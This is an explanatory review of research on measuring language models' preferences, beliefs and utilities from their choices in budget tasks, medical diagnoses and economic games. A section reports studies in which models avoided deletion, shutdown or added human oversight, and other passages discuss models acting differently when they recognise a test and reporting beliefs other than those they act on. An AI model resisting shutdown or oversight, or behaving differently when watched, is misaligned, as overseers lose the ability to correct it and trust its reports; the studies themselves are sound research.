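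The fact that the model gives up nothing by trying hard doesn't explain everything, because a model that was already doing its best shouldn't improve when someone asks it to try harder. The request might instead have changed what the model thought the judges wanted, such as a longer text. A fairer test of motivation would make the model give something up to try harder, for example by letting it stop early or by making it divide a limited number of tokens between two essays that fund different outcomes.

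Most preference measurements can't show whether V is positive or negative, because pairwise choices give only relative utilities. They therefore can't identify which outcomes the model would rather prevent. Adding "nothing happens" to the list of outcomes would provide a zero point.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) calls for measures designed for particular tasks and behaviours, and for testing even those measures across tasks and contexts. For the doses and seedlings, that would mean testing whether the same fitted function predicts donation advice, the choice between writing about vaccines or trees, and the quality of an essay that funds one or the other. Each test would need its own positive control, because a prompt that changes a model's advice may not affect its writing.

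## Predicting decisions under uncertainty and in games

In the budget experiments, the prompt specifies exactly what each dollar will buy, but a model diagnosing a patient has to decide without being told whether the patient is ill. Its decision therefore depends on the probability it assigns to illness and the weight it gives each kind of mistake. In a game, the outcome also depends on what another player does and on what happens in later rounds. To infer preferences from such decisions, a researcher has to estimate the model's beliefs, and sometimes its planning, along with its utilities.

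### The same diagnosis can fit different costs

Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease. What this reveals about its preferences depends on the probability it had in mind.

| Probability of heart disease | Saying "ill" is the better choice if a missed case is at least |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times as bad as a false alarm |
| 60% | two thirds as bad as a false alarm |

Let M be the loss from a missed case, F the loss from a false alarm and p the probability of illness. The expected loss is p × M for the answer "healthy" and (1 − p) × F for "ill". A model that minimises expected loss therefore answers "ill" when M/F is above (1 − p)/p. Someone who sees only the diagnosis can't tell whether the model gives missed cases much more weight than false alarms or assigns a high probability to illness.

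The losses can be measured by giving the model many patients, each with a probability of illness, because varying the probability plays the same role as varying prices in a budget experiment. This still works if the model can defer the decision and ask for more tests. Suppose the loss is 1 for a false alarm (F), 4 for a missed illness (M) and 0.5 for deferring. The best choice is then "healthy" when the probability of illness is below 12.5 percent, "ill" when it is above 50 percent, and deferral in between. The two probabilities at which the model switches give the ratios of the deferral loss to M and to F.

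### Inferring costs from medical decisions

Yamin and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models diagnosed structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The patient descriptions came from two public datasets and two statistical networks that clinicians specified.

For each patient, the model gave a probability of illness in one conversation and a decision in another. The decision prompt first asked whether the model could make a decision, and a "no" counted as deferral. Yamin and colleagues then used a logit model, with expected cost in place of utility, to find the costs that made each model's decisions most likely. They also asked the models for the costs directly, once for the condition in general and once for each patient.

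The table shows how often the model's decision was the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probability it had reported.

| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fitted to the decisions | 82% | 75% | 61% | 73% |
| Costs reported for the condition | 24% | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| Costs reported for each patient | 28% | 58% | 60% | 32% |

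The fitted costs described every model's decisions better than its reports did, though for Llama the advantage over the patient-specific reports was only about one percentage point. When asked, the models tended to rate missed cases as much worse, relative to false alarms, than their decisions implied.

The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because they were chosen to match these same decisions. The prompt for the self-reports also asked what the costs "should be", in one version for a clinical decision system that the model was helping to design. A model could answer that question sincerely and still decide by other costs, as a doctor might.

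A simple rule, such as always predicting deferral, would also have been a useful comparison. In some domains, the models deferred almost every time, which gives a fitted deferral cost close to zero, and the rule would predict very well there too. It's also unclear whether that low fitted cost reflects the models' utilities. Answering "no" when asked if it can make a diagnosis has no consequences for the model, and training may have taught it to be cautious about medical questions.

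### Whether the reported probability is the one behind the decision

The accuracy of the fitted costs depends on the accuracy of the reported probabilities, though random errors seem to have little effect. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 percent on average, the typical cost ratio changed by at most 2.5 percent.

A systematic error would matter much more. Suppose a model answers "ill" whenever the probability it acts on is at least 40 percent, but it always reports half that probability. The experimenter would see the answer switch at a reported 20 percent and conclude that the model weights a missed case 4 times as heavily as a false alarm, when the true ratio is 1.5.

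*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested models' reported probabilities without assuming how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a model gives a hundred patients the same 30 percent chance of illness but calls only some of them ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, the model used information missing from its report. This happened in all 16 combinations of model and medical domain.

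However, the reported probabilities usually left out little information. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by 5 to 6 percent on average for DeepSeek and the two versions of GPT-5, and by 15 percent for Llama. Choices also mostly shifted in a consistent direction as the reported probability rose. The one clear exception was Llama's decisions about fever. A model that misreported skilfully could pass both tests without believing its reports.

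Newer models do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's belief, could predict held-out answers. For the most capable models, this number ranked 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases correctly. A single reported probability had over 90 percent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

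Some of the questions stated the same decision problem in three ways. For example, the model was told to act if the probability was above 20 percent, told that a missed case was 4 times as costly as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win 4 points or lose 1. A model that minimises expected cost should switch to acting or betting at 20 percent in all three versions. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed switching points in every version. Weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the version, and often required a higher probability to bet. Risk aversion could explain this reluctance to bet, but costs inferred from one version would still not fit another.

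Smolin and Wilder also found a problem with asking for the probability in a separate conversation. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, about half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability given in a new conversation may therefore differ from the one the model used to decide. But the next experiment suggests that asking in the same conversation can change the decision.

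### Predicting the effect of new costs and new probabilities

If the fitted costs describe how a model decides, they should help predict how its decisions change when it is instructed to use different costs. Yamin and colleagues told the models the cost of each mistake and each deferral. They predicted how much this would improve each model's decisions by replacing the fitted costs with the instructed ones, keeping the reported probabilities the same, and calculating the best decision for each patient. The predicted improvement would generally be larger for a model whose fitted costs were far from the instructed ones.

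The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. One reason it wasn't higher is that the models often adopted the new costs only partly. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones but sometimes stopped short or overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 percent of cases for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning.

When Yamin and colleagues used the costs the models had actually adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. Estimating those costs requires the decisions that the instruction produced, so the 0.91 isn't a forecast, and 0.56 is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use such an instruction. The higher correlation does support the idea that the instruction worked by changing the costs while leaving the beliefs roughly the same.

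The same approach failed when the researchers changed the beliefs instead. They put the correct probability of illness in the prompt and combined it with the original fitted costs to predict the improvement, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. They had assumed that the costs would stay the same, but the models became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. When the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.75.

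Better information can't be the whole explanation, because the models also became more decisive when the prompt included their own earlier estimate. In that version, fitted costs matched 100 percent of the decisions of GPT-5 with high reasoning, up from 75 percent. The model may have just applied a cutoff to the estimate, such as answering "ill" above 50 percent. For any fixed cutoff, some set of costs fits the decisions perfectly, so this would be much like GPT-3.5 passing GARP by rescaling the returns in its prompt. The prompt also included a statement that someone had estimated the probability, which may have made a diagnosis seem more appropriate.

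Models can also have correct beliefs without making good decisions, or the reverse, when the penalties for errors are explicit. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models problems with a known correct probability and stated penalties, then divided the loss from each decision into two parts. The first is the loss from acting on the model's reported probability instead of the correct one. The second is the further loss, or gain, from not doing what the reported probability implies. In the example below, the true probability of illness is 30 percent, and the penalty is 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, so "ill" is the best answer.

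| Reported probability | Decision | Loss from the belief | Loss from not following it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Healthy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 30% | Healthy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | Ill | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the model makes the right decision despite reporting the wrong probability, perhaps because it acts on a different belief from the one it reports.

GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no costly mistakes on the simplest problems. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its own estimates. Even when the prompt stated the probability, it chose the best action only 87 to 90 percent of the time. Training models to report more accurate probabilities didn't necessarily improve their decisions, and training them to make better decisions didn't improve the probabilities they reported. An experimenter who infers costs from the choices of a model that isn't reasoning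 could therefore mistake its errors in applying probabilities for preferences.

### From choice tasks to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports the closest test so far of whether elicited utilities predict behaviour in a richer setting. The paper studies three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. It fits the same utility function to their answers to standard choice tasks and to their play in three games, then compares the results.

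The choice tasks came from fifteen instruments, ten of them established in research on people. Three used budget lines, including one based on the giving experiments of Fisman and colleagues. In others, the model chose between pairs of payments to itself and a passive recipient, or between money for itself and a benefit to the environment.

Each game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, the model and a partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The partner was a program that followed a rule stated in the prompt.

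- **Public goods game.** Each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but also benefits the other, and the two returns add up to more than one.
- **Collective-risk game.** If the two contributions together fall below a threshold, both players may lose part of what they kept.
- **Common-pool game.** Both players draw on a shared stock that can shrink or collapse.

The choices also had a stated effect on the environment, which didn't count towards either player's earnings. Each game had 500 scenarios with different returns, risks, partners and starting amounts.

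This variety helps separate motives that would otherwise lead to the same action. Suppose that in a one-round collective-risk game the threshold is 10, the partner contributes 5, and missing the threshold carries a 90 percent risk of losing everything. A selfish player should contribute 5 and keep 5, because contributing nothing leaves an expected 1 token. If the risk is instead 10 percent and the player would lose only a quarter of their tokens, contributing nothing leaves an expected 9.75, so a contribution of 5 suggests concern for something other than the player's own earnings.

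### The utility function and the choice rule

Abels and colleagues assumed that a model values an outcome according to

U = {w × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + v × E} / 10

X is the model's earnings, Y is the partner's earnings and E is the effect on the environment. The parameter w is the weight on money, v is the weight on the environment, and q is the weight on avoiding unequal earnings, so a negative q means a preference for inequality. The absolute values of the three weights add up to 1. The altruism parameter a divides the weight on money between the two players' earnings. At a = 0 only the model's own earnings count, and at a = 0.5 both players' earnings count equally.

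For example, suppose each token contributed in the last round of a public goods game returns 0.6 to the model and gives the partner 0.8. Contributing a token then costs the model 0.4. If the model's utility depends only on the two players' payoffs, contributing raises it when 0.8a > 0.4(1 − a), which means a must be above one third. The model should therefore contribute all 10 tokens if a = 0.5 and none if a = 0.

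A model may also fail to choose what it values most. Someone who sees it take a lot from the shared stock can't tell whether it cares little about its partner or just hasn't considered the next round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the utility function together with a rule for imperfect choice, in which the probability of choosing the number x is

P(x) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(x) + ω × P_one(x)] + ε/11

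P_full is a logit choice based on the utility expected over all the remaining rounds, and P_one is a logit choice based on the current round alone. ω is the probability of looking only one round ahead, and ε is the probability of a lapse, in which the model picks one of the 11 numbers at random. Three other parameters set how closely choices follow utility, how much P_full discounts later rounds, and how strongly the model tends to repeat its last choice.

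Suppose a full planner would contribute 5 tokens with probability 0.8, and a planner who looks only one round ahead would do so with probability 0.1. If ω is 0.25 and ε is 0.11, the probability of contributing 5 tokens is 0.89 × (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1) + 0.01, or about 57 percent.

For the choice tasks, which had no later rounds, Abels and colleagues kept only the lapses and the logit noise.

### Generous in choice tasks, selfish in games

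With no instructions about what to value, all three models weighed their own and the recipient's earnings about equally in the choice tasks, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in all three games. They also gave the environment a high weight in the choice tasks and a lower weight in the games. In the common-pool game, that weight was close to zero for every model. None of the models seemed to give much weight to inequality in either setting.

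To check whether poor planning explained the gap, Abels and colleagues used the parameters from the choice tasks to predict play in the final round, when there are no future rounds to plan for. The models still earned more for themselves than predicted in every game. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the benefit.

The final round of that game is very close to a budget choice. With returns of 0.6 and 0.8, the model gives up 0.4 tokens for every 0.8 its partner gains, the same rate as in one of Andreoni and Miller's questions about sharing with a stranger. How a model reached such a choice apparently mattered, though under the utility function it shouldn't.

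The models may not have been inconsistent, though. The recipient in the choice tasks was passive, while the partner in a game may have contributed nothing in earlier rounds, and people often stop contributing when that happens. The utility function has no term for reciprocity, so this reaction would be indistinguishable from selfishness. The models may also have given less weight to the payoffs of a partner that followed a fixed rule, or responded to the word "game" by trying to win.

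The comparison also uses one set of parameters fitted to all fifteen instruments together, so it shows that a broad set of choice tasks predicted play poorly, but not whether the budget lines alone would have predicted it better or worse.

### Instructed priorities

Abels and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 personas, each with different priorities described in words. For instance, one cared only about its own earnings, and another about the environment and equality. The researchers could compare the estimated weights with the intended ones for 23 of the personas. The table gives averages across the three models.

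| | Intended | Estimated from games | Estimated from choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Concern for money | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Concern for money | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Concern for money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Concern for the environment | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The models clearly followed extreme instructions about altruism, but their behaviour in the games was almost the same whether they were told that money was a third or half of what mattered. The estimate for purely environmental personas averaged 0.76, but it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game and only 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less in the common-pool game, or choices in that game may reveal less about the environmental motive.

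Across all the weights, the correlation between intended and estimated values was 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the choice tasks. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because many of the intended values were extreme, and even a rough response to the instruction then gives a high correlation.

The researchers also tested predictions in scenarios left out of the fitting. Weights estimated from behaviour predicted choices better than the intended weights did, even after the researchers refitted the parameters for imperfect choice. So the departures from the instructions were at least partly systematic. A version that fitted the weights but assumed nearly perfect planning did worse, so allowing for imperfect choice also helped. These comparisons are all between versions of the same approach, so they don't show how much better it is than a simple rule such as always contributing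 the same amount.

### What carried over between games

Estimates of the weights on money and the environment from one game generally agreed better with those from another game than with those from the choice tasks. The difference was smaller for altruism. These comparisons are across personas, so they mainly show that a model interprets the same instructions similarly in different games. They are weaker evidence about whether an uninstructed model has stable preferences.

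Abels and colleagues then used all the parameters from one game to predict choices in another without refitting, and compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner with the persona's intended priorities. The transferred parameters usually predicted the model's most likely action at least as accurately as the planner did. They were slightly less accurate in transfers to the common-pool game for Qwen and from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse.

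The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for both other games, perhaps because it shares features with each. Contributing has an immediate cost, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a collective loss, as in the common-pool game. Even a selfish player has a reason to hold back in the common-pool game, because taking too much lowers its own returns, so choices there may be weaker evidence about altruism.

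Besides their incentives, the games also shared 10 tokens a round, a choice from 0 to 10, a partner with a known rule and similar instructions. Some of what carried over may have been the models' response to this format. A fairer comparison would present the choice tasks in the same format and test whether their predictions improved.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. The games were short, the partners were predictable, and each game and persona had only one wording. With an unfamiliar partner, the researchers would also have to estimate the model's predictions of the partner's behaviour, because a wrong prediction could look like a preference. Fitting everything together may still not separate preferences from mistakes correctly, since several combinations may explain the same choices.

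### Measuring preferences close to the setting of use

Both studies suggest that researchers should fit preferences to decisions that closely resemble the ones they want to predict. If a diagnostic assistant will see a probability from another program, the experimenter should include one in the prompt when measuring the assistant's costs, because costs fitted without one may not apply. If a model will negotiate repeatedly with the same partner, its choices in a one-off giving task are a poor substitute for its choices in a repeated game. The results on donation advice and effort also support this, since rankings predicted advice much better than they predicted quality of work.

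Preferences measured this way, like utility functions fitted separately for each frame, may not carry over to other settings. They can also reflect mistakes specific to the setting, which is acceptable for prediction but misleading about what the model values. Collecting many decisions in the real setting is also often too expensive or dangerous, which is why researchers use simpler tasks.

An easy way to test whether a simple task predicts play well enough is to start with a choice that has the same payoffs in the task and the game, then change one feature at a time. The final round of the public goods game would suit this test. If each token the model contributes returns 0.6 to itself and 0.8 to its partner, the model can keep 10 tokens and give nothing, keep 9.6 and give 0.8, and so on down to keeping 6 and giving 8. An experimenter could first offer these 11 options as a plain menu with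 a passive recipient, then describe the recipient as a partner, then add a history of earlier rounds, and finally present the full game. If the model stopped being generous when the history was added, a reciprocity term might repair the utility function. If it stopped as soon as the prompt used the word "game", researchers would need to test budget choices under that wording before using them to predict play.

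## Deciding what a passed or failed test shows

A model can pass GARP on 25 budgets and still play a game in ways that its fitted utility function didn't predict. The model may have no stable preferences, it may have misjudged the other player, or the experimenter may have fitted the wrong formula. Changing one feature of the experiment would produce different results under each explanation, so the best response to a surprising result is usually another small experiment.

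The experimenter should first repeat every budget in new conversations, to see whether the answers are stable, and predict some held-out choices. The table lists what to check next.

| Result | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent but not predictive | Wrong utility formula | Test whether the missed choice satisfies GARP together with the old ones |
| | Fixed rule, such as an equal split | Replace one good with something worth much less |
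| | Training to be helpful whatever the stakes | Make effort use up something the model needs |
| Predictive in one setting only | Wrong beliefs | State the probabilities or the other player's strategy |
| | Role-play of a human | Refit the function with the human role removed |
| | Familiarity with a textbook experiment | Keep the payoffs and change the story |
| | Recognition of being tested | Put the same choice inside ordinary work |
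| Inconsistent but stable | Arithmetic error or misread prices | List what each bundle costs |
| | Wrong beliefs about what prices mean | Explain that a lottery set the prices |
| Inconsistent and unstable | No preference | Let the model answer "no preference" |
| | Switching between rules | Look for clusters in the repeated answers |
| | Careless mistakes | Let the model reason or use a calculator |

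### When predictions fail

GARP can show whether a prediction failed because the formula was wrong. With 75 dollars and both goods at 1 dollar, the fitted function predicts a purchase of 45 doses, but any purchase of more than 25 is consistent with the two choices in the running example. If the model buys 37, the formula is wrong, but another utility function could explain all three choices. If it buys 20, the new choice contradicts an earlier one, so no formula can explain all three. The experimenter should then look for a change in the model's beliefs, its rule or its reading of the prompt.

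Equal effort for every cause, as in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, is weak evidence that a model values the causes equally, because training may have taught it to do its best on every request.

Familiarity with textbook experiments is harder to rule out, because a new story can change more than how familiar the problem looks. When Cook and colleagues described the dictator game as a currency trade, offers moved towards zero. The new story may have removed the cues that link the problem to a famous game, or it may have made keeping the money seem appropriate for a trader. Testing several stories with the same payoffs would help separate these explanations.

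Wang and colleagues discuss whether the models' awareness of being tested could have affected the results, but didn't test this. They argue that it matters less in their experiments because the models had to do the tasks they chose and the "right" answer was far from obvious. The second argument is stronger, though a model could still pick the task it thinks a good assistant would pick. Researchers could check directly by giving a purchasing agent the same prices in a routine order and in an openly labelled experiment, then comparing the fitted utility functions.

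### When choices contradict each other

Suppose a model always spends its whole budget on the more expensive good. It buys 50 seedlings in budget 1 and 50 doses in budget 2. Each bundle would have cost only 50 dollars at the other budget's prices, so the model's CCEI is 0.5, even if it gives the same answers every time.

The model may have read "2 dollars per seedling" as "2 seedlings per dollar", or treated a higher price as a sign that a vaccine works better. It may also tend to pick larger numbers. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, five models forced to state a preference between two numbers picked the larger one 70 to 79 percent of the time. Listing the cost of each bundle should correct a misreading, and explaining that a lottery set the prices should remove the reason to infer quality from price. The experimenter could test for a preference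 for larger numbers by giving each good an irrelevant catalogue number and checking whether the model favours goods with higher ones.

Choices can also be inconsistent and still fairly predictable. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that picks the fourth version over some outcome should pick the better fifth version over it too. The models almost always recognised the better version when they compared two versions directly. But when they compared the versions with the other outcomes, the share of times they picked each version rose from worst to best without a dip in only 59.5 percent of cases on average. A version's place in the order still helped predict held-out choices.

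They also tested whether written reasoning reduces the contradictions. The table shows the share of cases with no dip.

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made the GPT models much more consistent, which suggests that many of their contradictions were careless mistakes. But GLM-4.5 became less consistent when it reasoned, so a researcher can't assume that reasoning will reveal a more consistent set of preferences.

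### Why behaviour alone can't identify preferences

All these checks assume that a model generally tries to get what it values and sometimes fails. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't justify this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it values, and a planner p, which turns those values into a policy π, the agent's behaviour in every situation:

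p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π. Any reward function R can fit it, because some planner produces π whatever R is. The table applies this to a model that always spends 60 percent of its money on doses.

| What the model values | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A^0.6 × B^0.4 | Picks the best affordable bundle |
| The exact opposite, −(A^0.6 × B^0.4) | Picks the worst affordable bundle |
| Nothing | Follows a 60/40 rule |
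| Following the 60/40 rule | Picks the best affordable bundle |

All four descriptions predict the same purchases at every price, so neither testing more budgets nor passing GARP can separate them. Afriat's theorem shows that some utility function fits any choices that pass GARP, but not that the model made those choices by picking the best bundle.

Preferring the simplest description does not reliably pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any program that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and saying that the agent values nothing adds almost nothing to that. Reversing both the values and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. A realistic description of a person, by contrast, has to specify many biases and how strong each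 one is. This last point is informal, and it applies less well to a model with very regular choices, since the function A^0.6 × B^0.4 is about as simple as the 60/40 rule. The reversed description is just as much of a problem for such a model, however.

Both descriptions predict the same purchases, but the difference matters to someone who wants to give the model what it values or guess what a more competent version would do. If the reversed description were true and a developer fixed the model's planning, the model would start spending everything on one good, a choice that has zero utility under the fitted function.

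### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must add "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people often agree about what others want, so people must already share some of these assumptions. The logit model makes one such assumption, that better options are chosen more often, which rules out the reversed description. Abels and colleagues added assumptions about what mistakes look like, such as random lapses and planning only one round ahead.

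Researchers can test such assumptions on models whose values they set themselves. Buchanan and Foster did this through training, and Abels and colleagues through instructions. Both sets of estimates came fairly close to the intended values. This is an advantage over studying people, but a model may act differently on values researchers gave it than on values it already had.

Varied settings help when researchers state in advance what each of the four descriptions predicts. For example, the fitted function predicts which of two listed bundles the model will take, while the 60/40 rule makes no prediction about that choice. Varied settings still can't solve the problem in principle, because someone can extend any of the descriptions to fit a new result.

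Evidence from inside the agent could help more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and believe from her cards that she will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations. Observing how she reached the decision would distinguish them, as long as the observer correctly identifies which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob.

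Mazeika and colleagues trained simple readouts to predict a language model's fitted utilities from its internal activity. As models got larger, the readouts came to predict choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. But the readouts are trained on those utilities, so they depend on the same assumptions. If the reversed description were true, a readout with the opposite sign would fit it using the same activity. The experiment that changed Gemma's choices by altering its internal activity is stronger evidence, though that activity may not represent what the model values.

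### Early goals or learned associations

Mazeika and colleagues interpret coherent utilities as value systems that emerge as models grow and could guide the models' behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models they tested named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. The alternative interpretation is that the utilities summarise associations learned from text and look coherent because the text has regular patterns. Larger models also have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data, but that explanation is consistent with both interpretations.

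The preferences among names and numbers show that regular choices don't require goals, so coherence alone is weak evidence of a goal. *Bouba Beats Kiki* had each model compare 200 pairs of items from each category, in both orders and under 50 similar prompts. The models favoured larger numbers, names that were more popular among babies born in 2020 (65 to 75 percent of the time) and, in most cases, prime numbers. It's hard to see what goal a preference for prime numbers would serve. But people have favourite numbers too, and they also care about things that matter, so the result doesn't show that models' rankings of lives or policies serve no goal either.

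Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy human choices. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B that two currencies had equal value and that people had chosen 12 units of one over 11 of the other. This doesn't show that people prefer the chosen currency, since 12 units are worth more than 11. Yet the models became more willing to accept a sure payment in that currency instead of a lottery.

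In another experiment, the prompt contained the abstract of a paper about loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. When the abstract reported that people weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, GPT-4o weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. When the abstract reported a ratio of 1.07, GPT-4o's ratio was 1.04. Qwen's ratio changed in the same direction but by less, from 1.17 to 1.05.

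The loss aversion result is weaker evidence of copying than the currency result, because its prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided and the currency prompt did not. Both experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about what models copy from training data. The models also copied less often when doing so lowered the expected payoff. In a version where people really did prefer one currency, 37.5 percent of runs favoured it when doing so was free, but only 17 percent did when it halved the expected payoff.

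### Trade-offs that concern the model itself

Outcomes such as deletion should be a better test of early goals. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) told eight models to maximise their points in a game where they could take 1, 2 or 3 points. In five versions, taking 3 points brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth, taking 2 points brought free time. They found coherent trade-offs in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version, and no trade-off in 26.

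Those figures may understate how systematic the choices were. To count as coherent, a model's choices had to shift only in one direction as severity rose, so one small reversal could disqualify them. In 11 of the 17 combinations classified as "weak", the share of runs picking the model's main option varied by more than 70 percentage points across severities. A model that always took 3 points was doing what the prompt asked, so its choices can't show whether it cared about the penalty.

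The individual patterns are more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 took 3 points when there was no chance of deletion and stopped taking them at the lowest risk above zero, yet it ignored the threat of shutdown at every severity. This looks more like a reaction to a particular threat than a general goal of staying in operation, although a model could reasonably mind permanent deletion more than a temporary shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided deletion only once the risk reached about 50 percent, which looks more like a trade-off between points and risk.

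Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoided penalties only to protect their future points. If so, telling the models that this was the final round should have removed the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which is good evidence against that explanation for Gemini. GPT-5's aversion to losing capabilities stopped being statistically significant, which Mikaelson and colleagues take as partial support for the explanation. But the final-round test used 10 samples per severity instead of 50. With so few samples, even an unchanged effect would have had a p-value of about 0.06, so the result is only weak evidence about GPT-5's reasons.

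### Does coherence grow with capability?

If utilities are early goals, we might expect them to become more coherent as models improve. Wang and colleagues found some support for this using choices that had consequences. When 20 models chose which questions to answer, the more capable ones had fewer preference cycles (correlation −0.67). For work tasks, the trend was no longer significant after they excluded models with strong position biases.

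Wang and colleagues also found preferences that training objectives don't obviously explain. For tasks with the same output length, models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words, than the shorter version of a creative one. This gap was larger in more capable models. Nearly every model's favourite questions were designed to elicit what models write when free to write anything. The preference for these questions fits learned associations well, because they call for text that models already tend to produce. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain, though models could have learned it from people's complaints about boring work. Wang and colleagues had no versions of the models from before assistant training, which would have helped show where these preferences came from.

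Ajayi and colleagues found that consistency did not improve steadily with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4. But their main score can be high even when a model's choices don't respond to the differences between an outcome's seven versions. A model that never picked any of the versions would have no dips and so a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, yet its choices changed unusually little from the worst version to the best. Their result is therefore weak evidence against consistency growing with capability.

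Learned associations seem to explain more of the evidence so far. Preferences change with context, often fail to carry over from choice tasks to games, and have little effect on the quality of models' writing. But the two readings aren't exclusive. An association that reliably affects what an agent does, even when the agent has to give something up to act on it, would be as important as a goal. Testing whether successive models make such sacrifices would therefore show more than further tests of coherence.

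### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes using consistency as a training signal. A program would generate budgets, record the model's choices and add a penalty of 1 − CCEI to the other training objectives. Nobody would have to label the answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the choices contradict each other. The program could describe the same budget in several ways, so that contradictions between wordings also count. A second model could search for budgets that expose new contradictions.

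The same idea works for beliefs. If a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 60 percent, someone can bet against both at those odds. When the winner of each bet collects 50 cents, that person gains 10 cents whatever the weather. Andrews uses the largest guaranteed profit as the penalty, which is zero only when the probabilities are consistent.

Such training could make models harder to exploit and their utilities easier to estimate. But the penalty doesn't depend on what the model values. A model that weighs doses against seedlings sensibly, one that buys only seedlings and one that always splits its money equally would all have a penalty of zero. Developers would still need other training signals, as Andrews acknowledges.

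A high CCEI would then be weaker evidence about a model's aims. In a model without this training, a high score at least gives researchers a reason to ask why its choices are consistent. After the training, the obvious explanation would be that a developer penalised every contradiction, and the model might have met the target by learning a simple rule. If the model's utilities began as loose associations, the training might also combine them into a single ranking that guides behaviour more strongly, which could be good or bad.

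Developers who use such a penalty should therefore disclose it and keep some goods, wordings and kinds of task out of the training. The model's consistency on these would show how far the training generalised. To learn whether the training also changed what the model values, researchers could compare its exchange rates before and after training, as well as its choices when it has to give something up.
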